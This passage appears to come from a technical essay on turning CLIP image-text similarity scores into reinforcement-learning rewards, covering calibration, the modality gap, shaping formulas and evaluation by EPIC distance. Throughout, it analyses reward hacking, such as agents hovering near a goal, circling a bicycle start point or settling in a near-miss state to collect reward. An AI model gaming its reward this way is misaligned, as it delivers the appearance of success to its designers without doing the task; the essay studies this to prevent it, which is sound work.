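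The probabilities CLIP assigns within a list of captions also need correction. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Levine, Pikus and colleagues compared these probabilities with the share of correct answers. When a well-calibrated model assigns its answers a probability of 80%, 80% of them are correct. For a ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million public pairs, the average discrepancy was 6.7 percentage points. Dividing all the scaled scores by a single number fitted on ImageNet reduced this to 1.4 points on other datasets. The best divisor was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, which would lower the odds of 7.4 to 1 to about 3.6 or 4.4 to 1. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that, after such a correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other classifiers it tested, including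 fine-tuned ones. This helps when choosing among captions, but it does not make a single score meaningful as a grade.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosine scores with human ratings for six models that compare sentences with other sentences. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 under one model had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1, but the average was 0.189 for pairs with that cosine under another model. Yet the six models ordered the pairs almost equally well. Tacheny then fitted a separate increasing curve for each model to convert its cosines into human ratings. The converted values largely agreed on new pairs, but they didn't match the ratings on datasets where people had rated sentences under different instructions.

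The same approach could work for CLIP, but someone would have to collect ratings, which is the work a CLIP reward is meant to avoid. An increasing curve also never changes the order of two scores, so if a shut drawer scores higher than an open one, it still will after calibration.

### Which scores one can compare

CLIP's training supports comparing several captions for one image (the rows of its table of scores) and several images for one caption (the columns). A reward for a fixed task compares images for one caption.

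A comparison that CLIP's training loss supports can still be inaccurate. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP's scores with people's ratings of how well pictures followed their prompts, using sets of pictures that different image generators had made from the same prompt. CLIP's scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with the ratings, while different people's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.7 with one another. CLIP's scores thus contain some information about which picture fits a sentence best, but clearly less than another person's ratings would.

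Comparing scores across tasks is much harder to justify. Suppose an agent scores 0.26 on "an open drawer" and 0.24 on "a kitchen". Even ideal scores would have different ceilings for these two captions. The ratio behind a caption's ideal score cannot exceed 1 divided by the caption's overall frequency, because a caption can accompany at most all of the images of a certain kind. The logarithm of this limit is 11.5 for a caption that accompanies one in 100,000 web images and 6.9 for one that accompanies one in 1,000. At a scale of 100, these ceilings differ by 0.046, more than twice the gap between the agent's two scores.

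Real scores also depend on the sentence. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024) searched a collection of driving photos for things such as "road" and "sky", which are visible in many of them. The range of scores changed with the search term, regardless of how well the pictures matched it, so no fixed threshold could separate matches from non-matches. The paper fits a threshold to the distribution of scores for each term. A designer who gives a bonus whenever the score exceeds 0.26 would also have to choose a new threshold for each task and each version of CLIP.

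### Why pictures and captions lie apart

This dependence comes partly from where the embeddings lie. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP puts images and texts in completely separate regions. They call this the modality gap, a modality being a type of data such as images or text. For 5,000 photos and captions from COCO, with embeddings on a sphere of radius 1, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart. The average cosine was 0.47 between two photos and 0.51 between two captions. By this measure, two unrelated photos are more similar than a photo and its own caption usually are.

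These figures also give an estimate of the score for an image and a caption picked at random. If all three describe the same embeddings, this average is

$$\frac{0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.15$$

because the average of all the image-text cosines is the dot product of the two centres. The kitchen photo's 0.26 is thus about 70% of the way from an average mismatched pair to an average matched pair in COCO.

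To see what the gap does to a reward, split an image embedding $v$ into the average image embedding $m$ and the image's deviation from it. The score with a text embedding $t$ is then

$$t \cdot v = t \cdot m + t \cdot (v - m)$$

The term $t \cdot m$ depends only on the sentence, so it can move all the scores for a task up or down but does not affect which frame scores higher. The gap is therefore a problem mainly for fixed thresholds and comparisons between tasks.

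Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and that two networks with different random starting weights have different cones. Training then preserves the separation between the cones. When they shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the contrastive loss went up, but not at higher temperatures. The starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that started with a gap of only 0.04 ended with one of 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues that the contrastive training itself produces the gap, and that "contrastive gap" would be a better name. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including data in which one modality carries more information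 than the other, and insufficient training.

*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the loss alone can produce a gap. In the experiment, two image encoders with identical starting weights were trained to match differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The experiment used no text, and there was no gap at the start. At a temperature of 0.01, equivalent to CLIP's scale of 100, a gap of 0.75 appeared. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the gap was only about 0.07.

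Their explanation is that, at low temperatures, the loss can fall without any improvement in the ranking. Suppose an image's own caption scores 0.28 and a wrong one scores 0.30. At a scale of 100, with just these two captions, the loss is 2.13. If the encoders halve the gaps between all scores, so that these two become 0.285 and 0.295, the wrong caption still scores higher, but the loss drops to 1.31. For an image whose own caption leads by 0.15, halving the lead adds only about 0.0006 to the loss. As long as some captions are hard to tell apart, narrowing the range of scores can therefore lower the overall loss. This would help explain why differences that matter to a reward can be as small as 0.02.

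Mager and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a modified loss, in which some of the negatives pair an image with another image or a text with another text. In the version with the most mixing, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.05, while the share of images for which the right caption came first fell only from 75.8% to 75.2%. The distances they report between matched pairs correspond to average scores of about 0.31 with the ordinary loss and 0.76 with the modified one, assuming the distances are squared, as is usual for this measure. Two models can therefore be about equally good at finding captions but give typical matches very different scores.

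Closing the gap does not necessarily improve the model. Fine-tuning at a temperature of 0.7 also closed it, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. Liang and colleagues found that shifting the trained model's embeddings could slightly improve classification, but a larger gap worked better for CIFAR-10 and a smaller one for satellite images.

### Could the scores be arbitrary?

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection. They study recommender systems, which learn an embedding for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. If a user has the embedding (2, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predicted interest is 3 for the first film and 1 for the second. The cosine between the films is 0, so they appear to have nothing in common. Multiplying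 the first number of every film by 10 and dividing the first number of every user by 10 changes the user to (0.2, 1) and the films to (10, 1) and (10, −1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98.

With one common training objective, the loss is the same for either version, so the cosines depend on which one training happens to produce. Steck and colleagues show that, in an extreme case, an equally good solution makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Another common objective penalises the sizes of the user and item embeddings separately, which rules out such rescaling. Their proof covers only linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. They suggest training on the cosine itself as one remedy.

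CLIP does train on the cosine. Rescaling one of its dimensions in this way would generally change the normalised embeddings, and therefore the scores and the loss. Bouhsine (2026) makes this argument generally in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* and names CLIP as a model in which the problem never arises. He accepts the warning for models that train on dot products and normalise only afterwards.

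Bouhsine seems right about the scores between images and texts, but his argument establishes less than his defence of cosine similarity suggests. Ruling out free rescaling makes a score depend on the data and the loss, but doesn't make it a measure of truth or progress. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines from the other objective are the most meaningful. CLIP's loss also doesn't compare images with each other, so it constrains their similarity only indirectly. This matters if a designer replaces the sentence with a picture of the goal. How high the scores are is also partly a matter of convention, for the reasons Mager and colleagues give.

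### Searching a collection and rewarding an agent

CLIP's success at image search is weaker evidence that it works as a reward than it may appear. A search ranks a fixed and varied collection, in which a matching picture might score 0.30 and most others about 0.15. If the lighting or camera angle changes a score by 0.01, the right pictures still rank highest. The order of the thousands of pictures that nobody looks at also hardly matters.

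A reward has to rank nearly identical frames, and every score counts. The difference between an open and a shut drawer may be no larger than the effect of moving the camera. Zhou and colleagues took pictures of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints and found that CLIP's embeddings clustered by viewpoint instead of by task. Each task's pictures also matched their own instruction only slightly better than the other instructions. They describe the reward as "only a weak ordinal signal", meaning it ranks pictures roughly but does not measure whether they are correct.

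The agent also influences which frames receive a score. As an invented example, suppose frames with a shut drawer score 0.24 on average and frames with an open drawer score 0.26. Irrelevant details such as the arm's pose add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.01. If we pick one frame of each kind at random, the open drawer scores higher 92% of the time, which would be respectable for a search. But an agent may see 10,000 frames with a shut drawer before it first opens the drawer. If the variations are independent, the highest-scoring of those frames will score about 0.279, higher than 97% of the frames with an open drawer.

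## Ways of turning a score into a reward

A CLIP score measures the similarity between one image and one sentence, but an agent collects reward over a whole episode. The designer therefore has to decide what to compare each score with and when to give the agent a reward based on it. These decisions can change which behaviour receives the most reward, even when every score stays the same.

### The raw score at every step

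The simplest CLIP reward is the score itself. If $v_t$ is the embedding of the picture at step $t$ and $g$ is the embedding of the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1, the reward is

$$r_t = c_t = v_t \cdot g$$

Rocamonde and colleagues used this formula in their main humanoid experiments. It assumes that CLIP can judge each frame on its own, and that every extra step near the goal deserves more reward. The second assumption suits kneeling, since the researchers count an episode as a success only if the robot holds the pose for at least half of the steps. It suits opening a drawer less well, because the drawer only has to be opened once.

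Suppose the drawer task allows 100 steps and the first picture scores 0.22. One policy hovers with the gripper at the handle and gets 0.25 at every step. Another gets 0.24 for 79 steps and then opens the drawer at step 80, which scores 0.27 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the returns are

$$100 \times 0.25 = 25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 79 \times 0.24 + 0.27 \approx 19.2$$

CLIP gives the open drawer the highest score, but hovering earns more in total because it continues for 20 more steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering still earns more, 15.8 compared with 13.3. Without discounting, even if the episode continued to step 100 with the drawer open at a score of 0.27, finishing would earn only 24.6, still less than hovering. The episode would have to last 119 steps for the higher score to make up for the 79 slightly lower ones.

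Subtracting 0.3 from every score would also reverse the preference, because hovering would then earn −5 and finishing about −4.8. A constant shift doesn't change which behaviour earns more when all episodes have the same length, but it can when the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends. The modality gap can therefore affect the preference too, because it raises or lowers all the scores for a sentence together. If failure also ends the episode, subtracting a large constant may mean that the agent earns most by failing quickly.

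### Paying for the change in score

The agent can instead receive the difference between successive scores:

$$r_t = c_t - c_{t-1}$$

Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel, so the undiscounted return is the last score minus the first. Finishing now earns 0.27 − 0.22 = 0.05, more than the 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03 for hovering. Finishing still earns more with a discount factor of 0.99, but the returns are closer, at 0.034 for finishing and 0.030 for hovering if both policies reach their first plateau at the first step.

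*MineDojo* (2022) trained agents in the game Minecraft with MineCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on videos of the game. MineCLIP compares the last few seconds of play with a sentence describing the goal and several other sentences, and a softmax turns the scores into a probability for the goal. When the reward was this probability, agents tended to stare at an object such as a portal without walking up to it, which is close to the hovering example. Rewarding the change in probability worked better for objects that stay in one place.

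Rewarding the change in probability worked much worse for tasks involving animals. Agents trained this way never managed to hunt a cow and succeeded at milking one 7.6% of the time. Other agents received the probability itself, minus the $1/N$ expected from guessing among $N$ sentences, with negative values set to zero. They succeeded at hunting 83.5% of the time and at milking 64.5% of the time. The change reward likely did worse because an animal can wander out of view, which lowers the agent's reward for something it didn't do.

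Subtracting $1/N$ and setting negative values to zero seem to matter a great deal, because agents rewarded with the unadjusted probability never caught a cow either. *MineDojo* justifies the adjustment on the grounds that probabilities below the guessing level are unreliable. The adjustment also removes a steady reward for frames that contain no information about the task. That reward could have given agents a reason not to finish.

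*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), also set in Minecraft, guards against hovering in another way. Its agents receive a MineCLIP reward only when the score, smoothed over 50 steps, reaches a new maximum for the episode, so hovering at a constant score is rewarded only once. But the size of the reward depends on how far the score is above a fixed floor, not on how much it has improved, so ten small improvements earn roughly ten times as much as one large one. A score of 25 on the paper's scale earns only 0.02, compared with 1 for obtaining the item.

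### Potential-based shaping

The danger of extra rewards was known long before CLIP. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, as Klassen recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

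$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding $F$ does not change which policies are optimal. Apart from discounting, the agent now loses as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it, so circling gains it nothing. Ng and colleagues also showed that, unless one knows more about the environment, adding a reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal.

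Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens when an episode ends after $N$ steps. The potentials in between cancel, and the return $G$ becomes

$$G' = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can change the best policy because it depends on where the agent stops, whereas the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. In an example by Grześ, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward but a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the ending with no reward becomes the agent's best choice. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when time runs out, fixes this.

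With that remedy and no other reward, finishing and hovering would both earn −0.22 in the drawer example (without discounting), so the agent would have no reason to open the drawer. Rewarding the change in score favoured finishing only because it kept the final potential, so it was the real objective and not a harmless addition to another reward.

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the reward it is added to. If the agent also received 1 for opening the drawer, finishing would earn 0.78 and hovering −0.22, however wrong the CLIP scores were. Bad scores could slow learning but could not make hovering the better policy. Someone would still have to detect when the drawer is open, though, and a CLIP reward is often meant to replace that detection.

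The guarantee does not cover learning speed either. Klassen notes that an ideal potential equals the return that the best policy would get from each state, which makes learning easy. A CLIP score would have to resemble that return, so tracking progress matters more than judging whether the sentence is true of the picture. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, shaping made a simulated humanoid learn only slightly faster, although it was less sensitive to the scale of the rewards than using the potential directly as the reward.

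### Reward-Zero's potential and its bonus

*Reward-Zero* builds a potential from two CLIP scores, one between the current picture and the goal sentence and one between the current picture and the first picture of the episode:

$$\Phi_t = 0.7\,(v_t \cdot g) - 0.3\,(v_t \cdot v_0)$$

The second term is based on the assumption that looking different from the start is a sign of progress. This is reasonable for a drawer that starts shut, but knocking over a cup also changes the picture. A 0.1 drop in similarity to the first picture raises the potential by 0.03, nearly as much as the 0.035 gained when opening the drawer raises the goal score from 0.22 to 0.27.

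The method's basic reward is either the potential or its change from one step to the next. It adds a completion bonus, which with the default settings in the method's description is

$$B_t = 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(\Phi_t - 0.7)}} \times \big(1 + \max(0,\ \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})\big)$$

The fraction is close to 0 when the potential is far below 0.7, equals one half at 0.7, and approaches 1 as the potential rises above 0.7. The last factor adds a little when the potential has just risen.

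The guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not cover this bonus, because the agent receives it for as long as it stays near the goal, and no later penalty cancels it when the agent leaves. The last factor also rewards increases in the potential without penalizing decreases, as the bicycle reward did. The guarantee would not cover using the potential itself as the basic reward either.

With CLIP scores, however, the bonus can hardly ever become large. The goal score cannot exceed 1, so the potential cannot exceed 0.7 unless the current picture has a negative similarity to the first one. Real scores are far lower. Take a very good goal score of 0.4 and a similarity to the first picture of 0.47, which Liang and colleagues found on average for two photos of unrelated scenes. The potential is then only

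$$0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.47 \approx 0.14$$

and the bonus is about 0.002. For an open drawer with a goal score of 0.27 and a similarity to the first picture of 0.9, the potential is −0.08 and the bonus 0.0002. If the experiments used these formulas and defaults unchanged, the bonus contributed almost nothing. (A test of different bonus weights lists 0.1 as the default instead of 0.5, which would make it smaller still.)

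The threshold of 0.7 probably comes from another version of the method, in which a generative vision-language model captions the image and a text encoder compares the caption with the goal. Two similar sentences can easily have a cosine similarity of 0.7. *Reward-Zero* advises setting the threshold below the potential expected at completion, which for CLIP would mean a value near zero.

Lowering the threshold would bring back the hovering problem. Suppose the threshold is −0.1 and pictures with the drawer still shut have a similarity of 0.92 to the first picture. The bonuses then add up to about 24.9 for hovering and 19.2 for finishing, almost the same returns as with the raw score. The change in potential favours finishing by only 0.02, far too little to offset that gap.

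### Comparing with a neutral or opposite sentence

Much of what raises or lowers a score has nothing to do with the goal. Goal-baseline regularisation, which Rocamonde and colleagues propose, tries to reduce this influence with a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state. For "a humanoid robot kneeling" the baseline sentence is "a humanoid robot". If $b$ is its embedding and $p_t$ is the point closest to $v_t$ on the straight line through $b$ and $g$, the reward is

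$$r_t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,v_t - g\,\big\|^2$$

The designer sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The effect is easier to see after splitting the distance into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

$$r_t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|p_t - g\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\alpha)^2\,\|v_t - p_t\|^2$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the reward is the raw score. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the part at right angles has a quarter of its original weight. At $\alpha = 1$ it has none, so the reward depends only on how much better the picture fits the goal sentence than the baseline sentence. If better lighting then raises the scores for "a drawer" and "an open drawer" by 0.01 each, the reward stays the same.

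This assumes that the difference between the two sentences points in the same direction as the difference between the corresponding pictures. Because that direction may leave out something relevant, Rocamonde and colleagues do not recommend setting $\alpha$ to 1. They found that most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either 0 or 1, but they used $\alpha = 0$ in their main humanoid experiments.

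Another approach compares changes in embeddings. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) subtract the embedding of the robot's first image from the embedding of its current image. They then compare the result with the difference between the embeddings of a goal image and an image of the starting situation. A user could specify a task with two photos from the internet, such as one of a closed microwave and one of an open microwave. For goals given in language, comparing changes also separated goal images from others better than comparing raw embeddings did.

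Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, use a sentence and its opposite, such as "open microwave" and "close microwave". With $h$ as the embedding of the opposite sentence, the reward is

$$r_t = (v_t - v_0) \cdot (g - h)$$

Multiplying this out gives four CLIP scores:

$$r_t = (v_t \cdot g - v_t \cdot h) - (v_0 \cdot g - v_0 \cdot h)$$

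The reward is therefore how much the goal sentence's lead over its opposite has grown since the first frame. If "an open drawer" scored 0.22 and "a closed drawer" 0.25 at the start, and they now score 0.27 and 0.24, the reward is 0.03 − (−0.03) = 0.06. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, and so does any advantage that one sentence has in every frame. But the task needs a clear opposite, and the episode should start in that state. The agent also receives this reward again at every step, so it can still earn more by hovering.

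Adeniji and colleagues plotted the scores of this CLIP construction and two video-based models during expert performances of robot tasks, and found them very noisy. They therefore used the scores as a reward only in pretraining, when the agent practised many different instructions. In this phase the agent also received a reward for novelty, with nine times the weight of the score-based reward. It then learned the actual task from a hand-written reward.

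Their main language reward came from R3M, a model trained on videos of people's activities. They tried CLIP instead on only one task, picking up a cup, and pretraining with it also worked reasonably well. This is weak evidence that the sentences mattered, because without a novelty reward, R3M worked about as well when the instructions were snippets of Shakespeare as when they were sensible. With the novelty reward, the sensible instructions worked much better.

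### Rival goals and a threshold

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turn CLIP scores into a yes-or-no reward. They compare the picture with the goal and with other goals, and calculate the goal's probability as CLIP's own training does:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{s\,v_t \cdot g}}{\sum_{l} e^{s\,v_t \cdot l}}, \qquad r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

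The sum runs over the embeddings $l$ of all the goals in the list, including $g$, and $s$ is the logit scale. The designer chooses the threshold $\theta$. The episode ends when the reward is 1 or time runs out. Staying below the threshold earns nothing, and with discounting, an agent that succeeds sooner earns more.

Baumli and colleagues draw the rival goals at random from a set of tasks that are possible in the environment, and keep the same rivals throughout training so that a given picture always gets the same reward. The choice of rivals can determine whether the reward works. If the rivals to "an open drawer" are "an open door" and "a lit lamp", a picture of a closed drawer may well pass the threshold at the first step, since only the goal mentions a drawer. The rivals for this task would need to include "a closed drawer".

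The number of rivals matters as well. At a logit scale of 100 and a threshold of 0.9, the goal must lead a single rival by

$$\frac{1}{100}\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.022$$

If nine rivals have the same score, the required lead doubles from 0.022 to 0.044. An open drawer that scores 0.27 against 0.25 for "a closed drawer" leads by only 0.02, which narrowly misses even the lower requirement. Lowering the threshold catches more real successes but also accepts more false ones, and a false success ends the episode before the agent can do the task.

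### One score for a whole video

*RoboCLIP*, which scores a video of the whole episode, gives the agent nothing until the last step $T$, when it receives

$$r_T = z_{\text{video}} \cdot z_{\text{text}}$$

The encoder is S3D, not CLIP as the name suggests. S3D is a video model trained on short clips of people's everyday activities and descriptions of them. The reward is an unnormalized dot product rather than a cosine similarity.

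Unlike a single frame, a video shows which way the drawer is moving. The agent also gains nothing by staying near the goal for longer, unless the resulting video fits the sentence better. But the agent gets only one score for an episode of 128 steps (of which the encoder sees 32 frames), so it has no direct information about which actions helped.

In Meta-World tests on closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button, the agents learned first from this reward and then from the benchmark's own. Before the second stage, they earned more than twice as much of the benchmark's reward as agents trained with two methods for imitating a demonstration. This suggests that a single score at the end can be enough for simple tasks. But these tasks may be unusually easy to learn from so little feedback, because an untrained arm will probably push a drawer shut by accident far more often than it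 will pull one open.

### Wording the goal

Every CLIP reward also depends on how its sentence is worded. CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe what a picture shows. "An open drawer" is a natural caption for a photo of the finished task, while "open the drawer" is more likely to appear in instructions, perhaps next to a picture of a shut drawer with an arrow on the handle. By the reasoning about ideal scores, the description should separate success from failure better than the command.

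The wording of the sentence can also affect when the score peaks. "A robot opening a drawer" describes the middle of the task, so its score may fall once the drawer is open and the arm has moved away. An agent that receives the raw score could then get more reward by pulling slowly or stopping halfway. A description of the end state should score highest when the task is done, if CLIP responds to it correctly.

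Baumli and colleagues compared four ways of asking an agent to open an app on a phone, and found that longer, more descriptive sentences worked better. They suggest that "Screenshot of [app] on Android" helps more than a command such as "Open [app]" because CLIP learned from captions. This is some evidence for using descriptions, but it isn't conclusive, because the first wording also adds the words "screenshot" and "Android", and that extra detail could explain the improvement.

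*Reward-Zero* also describes its goals as end states, for example "The cabinet drawer is fully open". It does not use commands because generative models tended to repeat a command's wording in their captions even before the robot had done anything. CLIP writes no captions, so this problem cannot affect its scores.

Commands and descriptions of actions can suit encoders that learned from other kinds of text. MineCLIP learned from speech in Minecraft videos, and *MineDojo* uses goals such as "shear a sheep". The action phrases in *RoboCLIP* also suit its model, which learned from clips of activities. Adeniji and colleagues' pair "open microwave" and "close microwave" is a less natural choice for CLIP. "Open microwave" can describe a picture, but "close microwave" reads as a command or as a microwave that is nearby. "A closed microwave" would avoid both readings.

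## What it means for a score to track task success

Researchers have to check whether any reward built from CLIP scores tracks task success. They use different tests for this, and a reward can pass one and fail another. Rocamonde and colleagues train agents and see whether they do the task, and they also compare the CLIP reward with correct answers on a fixed set of states. Baumli and colleagues count how many successes their reward detects and how many failures it wrongly counts as successes.

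### Six standards and ten states

As another invented example, suppose a drawer task has only ten states. In five of them the drawer is open, and the CLIP score is 0.28. In four it is shut, and the score is 0.20. In the tenth the gripper has hooked the handle but the drawer is still shut, and the score is 0.30. This near miss counts as a failure.

| Standard | What it requires | Result for the ten states |
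|---|---|---|
| Best state | The highest-scoring state is a success | Not met |
| Ranking | Every success scores higher than every failure | True of 20 of the 25 pairs |
| Correlation | Scores and success go together across a set of states | 0.73 |
| Threshold | A cut-off separates successes from failures with known error rates | 83% precision, 100% recall |
| Trained policy | An agent trained to maximise the score does the task | Not met if the agent can reach the near miss and stay there |
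| Progress | The score rises during a successful run | Depends on the run |

Precision is the share of states above the threshold that are successes, and recall is the share of successes that are above it. With a threshold of 0.25, all five open drawers and the near miss pass, so precision is 5/6. Raising the threshold above 0.28 would leave only the near miss. Precision also depends on how common each kind of state is. If an agent produces nine near misses for every open drawer, precision at the 0.25 threshold is at most 10%.

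Progress depends on the order of the states in time. In a successful run, the scores might be 0.20 for a shut drawer, 0.30 for a hooked handle and 0.28 for an open drawer, so the score would fall at the moment of success.

If the set contains both successes and failures, a perfect ranking guarantees that the highest-scoring state is a success, that the correlation is positive, and that any threshold between the lowest-scoring success and the highest-scoring failure makes no errors. An error-free threshold also guarantees a perfect ranking. The other standards guarantee much less. For example, an open drawer could have the highest score even if every other open drawer scores below the shut ones.

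Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee that a trained agent succeeds. In the earlier example with a 100-step limit, the open drawer had the highest score, but hovering at the handle earned more in total. A sparse reward also ranks states perfectly, but it shows no progress until the task is done, so an agent may never find a success to learn from. A score that rises throughout every successful run can still rank states wrongly, because it may be highest in some failure that none of those runs passes through.

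An agent can succeed at a task even if its reward ranks states incorrectly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, while the learned reward puts A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B. An agent can also succeed because of the environment's rules. In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches the agent to keep it up. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule before testing CLIP.

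### EPIC distance

Training an agent is also an expensive way to test a reward, and a failure may be the fault of the learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which measures the difference between two reward functions directly. Its first stage removes potential-based shaping. For a step from state $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, it replaces the reward $R$ with

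$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn at random. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same $C(R)$. The second stage computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

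The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the distance.

Rocamonde and colleagues derive a simpler form for tasks in which the true reward is 1 in success states and 0 elsewhere. Both this reward and the raw CLIP score depend only on the state the agent arrives in, so the first stage merely subtracts a constant. The correlation becomes

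$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Here $p$ is the share of successes in the sample, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of successes and failures, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. In the ten-state example, the failures average 0.22 and $\sigma$ is 0.0412, so

$$\rho = \frac{0.5}{0.0412}\,(0.28 - 0.22) \approx 0.73, \qquad D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.73}{2}} \approx 0.37$$

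Rocamonde and colleagues overstate the link when they write that the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward "depends entirely" on this correlation. Suppose five failures score 0.22, four successes score 0.30 and one success scores 0.20. The correlation is again 0.73, but the highest-scoring state is now a success. Or suppose five successes score 0.25, four failures score 0.24 and one failure scores 0.10. Every success outscores every failure, yet the correlation is only 0.43 and the EPIC distance rises to 0.53. By EPIC distance, this reward is worse than the one whose highest-scoring state is a failure.

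The distance also ignores how episodes end, because Gleave and colleagues assume that they never do. The reward for a change in score can be written as

$$c_t - c_{t-1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \big[\gamma c_t - c_{t-1}\big]$$

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping and the remaining term is the raw score times a constant, so the EPIC distance between the raw score and the change in score is zero for any discount factor below 1. In the 100-step drawer example, however, hovering received more reward than opening the drawer under the raw score but less under the change in score.

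### Which states are in the sample

EPIC distance depends heavily on the sample, even when each state's score stays the same. Without the near miss, the correlation in the ten-state example is 1 and the distance is 0. In a sample of only open drawers and near misses, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a simulated maze. They built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on steps from random movement and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, neither of which often came near that spot. On a mixture of the two it was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage had a true return of about −30, while one trained on the true reward had −5.

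For their humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues hand-labelled pictures from policies saved during the training run that got the highest reward from their largest CLIP model. This is a sensible choice because the pictures include states that training on that model's score led to. But agents trained with a smaller CLIP model may end up in other states, so the same pictures may be a less reliable test of the smaller model.

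*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a different objection to EPIC. EPIC's first stage pairs states at random, so it evaluates a learned reward on steps outside the reward's training data, where its values may be inaccurate. This matters little for a raw CLIP reward, which depends on a single image regardless of how the agent reached the state shown.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. If $R$ is the true reward, the loss is at most

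$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ has to be large enough that no step is more than $K$ times as common under either reward's best policy as in the sample. In the ten-state example, an agent that stays in the near miss spends all its time in a state that makes up a tenth of the sample, so $K$ is at least 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a root-mean-square reward of 0.71, the limit is about 4,200. But the agent cannot lose more than 100, the return from being in a success state forever. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9998 before the limit told us anything. If the sample leaves out the near miss altogether, no value of $K$ is large enough.

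Still, EPIC distance often predicts how well an agent will do. In the maze, learned rewards with distances of 0.1 or less produced agents nearly as good as an expert, and those with distances of 0.4 or more produced poor ones. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found a correlation of 0.78 between EPIC distance and the return lost. Their own distance, which also accounts for where each action can lead, had a correlation of 0.86. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. These results support measuring a reward's distance from the true one before training, but random rewards are unlikely to resemble CLIP's errors, which may well be concentrated in near misses.

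### Why training can magnify a small error

A correlation weights each state by how often it occurs in the sample, but training changes how often the agent visits each state. The near miss is one state in ten before training, but it can become the only state the agent visits.

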